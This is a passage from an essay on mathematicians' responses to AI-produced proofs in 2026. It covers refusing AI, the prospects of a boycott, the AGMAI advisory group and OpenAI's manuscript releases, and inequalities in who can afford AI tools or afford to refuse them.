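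A vegan number theorist can still begin a theorem with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", as everyone did until November 2026, and leave readers to decide whether to accept the proof by Alpöge and Claude. Mathematicians already mark theorems that depend on the axiom of choice, which some of them prefer to avoid. But an author who treats every AI result as an assumption will soon have long lists of assumptions that most readers will find pointless. It is simpler to apply the word "vegan" to how people work and let them cite whatever they like.

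Even so, they and AI would not be independent of each other. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Diego Córdoba told an interviewer that he and Luis Martínez-Zoroa use pencil and paper and no AI. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof nevertheless relied on a strategy closely related to theirs. A mathematician who publishes openly can refuse to use AI but has little control over whether AI uses their work. One survey respondent wanted new licences that would let everyone read a preprint but forbid companies to train models on it.

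Windows on Theory also uses chess to argue that rejecting AI completely would be unwise even for people who do mathematics for fun or in competitions. Chess is thriving although computers are far stronger than people. Strong players prepare with computers, but the rules forbid them to consult one during a game, and tournament officials enforce this. Mathematicians could enforce the same ban in an examination or a contest, but they can't supervise three years of research.

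Vegans also give up a way of catching their own mistakes. A reader of Harris's newsletter who works on AI replied that almost every long paper contains serious errors, and said they mainly used AI in mathematics to check proofs. The reader offered trial refereeing to people without ChatGPT subscriptions. A vegan could instead formalize a proof by hand in Lean, which isn't an AI system, but this takes far longer.

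### Can mathematicians slow the change?

Weinreich calls the belief that mathematicians will need AI tools to stay current "determinism". Etingof and Gerovitch come close to this belief when they write that mathematicians are unlikely to stop the process or substantially slow it. In their introduction, they base this mainly on the speed of recent progress and the business interests behind it. Those are good reasons to expect companies to keep improving AI, but weaker reasons to expect every mathematician to adopt it, because mathematicians control hiring, refereeing and prizes, and so decide much of what a career in mathematics requires.

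One survey respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but feels pressure to keep up with those who do, and promised to follow any norms the whole field agreed on. Nobody can see private use, so a norm against it would be hard to enforce. Jobs, grants and joint projects with companies are much more visible. Harris heard that at least five young people at the Utah conference thought any colleague who went to work with an AI lab should be shamed. Such pressure might work, but it would be hardest on people who couldn't find an academic post.

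Chu believes mathematicians have power because AI companies need them to check proofs, write up results and lend prestige. But almost everyone would have to join a boycott for it to work. Suppose a company wants one expert to vouch for a proof, 20 people are qualified, and each has a 90% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Chu draws a comparison with unions, which punish strikebreakers. Solidarity of this kind could raise that chance by making people's decisions less independent. Lean weakens a boycott by reducing a company's need for outside experts to check proofs.

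Mathematicians have still organized quickly. In the six weeks after Weinreich first circulated the essay, about 150 wrote in response, which led to the Association for Human Mathematics. The Fields medallists' letter also prompted OpenAI to approach several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. They take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

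OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, that an internal model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Later that month the advisory group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, all from an internal model. Two days later the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's central point and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

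OpenAI published rules for revision and citation with the manuscripts, and said that the group was helping it to develop good practices. So mathematicians seem to have had some influence on how the company releases results, but no visible influence on how fast it produces them. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that the group will not advise on the pace of OpenAI's internal progress. The proofs announced in October and November also suggest that Etingof and Gerovitch were right about speed, although three months is a short time to judge a movement.

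Baker uses AI for everything from proving theorems to proofreading exams, and sees little point in debating whether it is good or bad now that it exists. Baker compares AI to nuclear weapons, saying that what matters is preventing people from destroying civilization with them. But the comparison supports Baker's opponents at least as much, because governments have limited nuclear weapons by treaty even though they can't uninvent them.

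Braun, a mathematician at the University of Kentucky, accepts in *Transforming Mathematics* (2026) that AI will transform the profession, but thinks it would be a "tragic missed opportunity" if AI alone determined how. Braun would begin with compassion and justice, and with the needs of students and the people treated worst in mathematics. Braun also considers it a myth that mathematicians must use current AI technologies from current companies. Some mathematicians are discussing systems of their own, trained on good public data, limited in scope, and free or cheap to use. These would probably be weaker than the companies' best models, but they may be good enough for finding references or checking a lemma.

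Braun's main advice is not to rush. Braun accepts temporary adjustments but wants wide discussion, including with schoolteachers, before any permanent decisions. This conflicts with Harlev's request that departments announce new hiring criteria at once, and people applying for jobs this winter can't wait for a long consultation. A department could announce criteria for one year and promise to review them. A useful test of Etingof and Gerovitch's reforms, suggested by Braun's argument, is whether they would be worth making without AI. Rewarding exposition passes easily, since Thurston wanted it in 1994. Relying less on papers is harder to defend by that test, because papers were better evidence of ability before LLMs.

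### Who can afford to use AI, or to refuse it?

Unequal access to AI was one of the worries behind the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Of the 181 survey respondents who answered a question about paying for AI subscriptions, 62% paid for their own. A department or university paid for 23%, an adviser or research group paid for 20%, and 12% had free access from an AI lab (respondents could choose more than one answer). One respondent feared a "class struggle" between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't. Even a well-funded department can't buy the companies' internal models, so AGMAI warned of a two-tier system.

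Refusing can also be expensive. A tenured professor loses little by turning down a free subscription or $400 an hour, but a postdoc between contracts may need both. In her post on Proofs and Prompts, Tumpach writes that she trained some AI models in late 2025, and that most of the mathematicians who did this work were in precarious situations. Her guess that there were millions of them is surely far too high, but her point doesn't depend on the number.

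Tumpach proposes that every mathematical paper include a paragraph on the resources its author had, alongside any disclosure of AI use. In her own example, she says she has no professional AI account. She also says that her permanent position is not in the country where her family lives, so she holds a temporary one and supports herself through a competitive scholarship. In her view, a mathematical career depends first on resources, then on reputation and contacts, and only then on good ideas.

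Such a paragraph would help a committee compare a theorem that took someone three years alone with one that took a well-funded group a month. It could also distinguish a mathematician who refuses AI from one who can't pay for it. But authors would have to reveal private circumstances, and a prejudiced referee might think less of someone with a temporary post and no assistants. Journals could ask only about what bears directly on the work, such as time free from teaching, paid help, and which AI models the author used and what they cost.

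They could also ask about money from AI companies. Raskin says he keeps hearing that Anthropic or OpenAI quietly pays people in leading positions in mathematics, who don't necessarily disclose it. He calls this "toxic". Weinreich raises a similar concern about First Proof, a project in which mathematicians evaluated proofs by AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies funded the project. Its directors were unpaid, but some of the money went to research grants for the referees.
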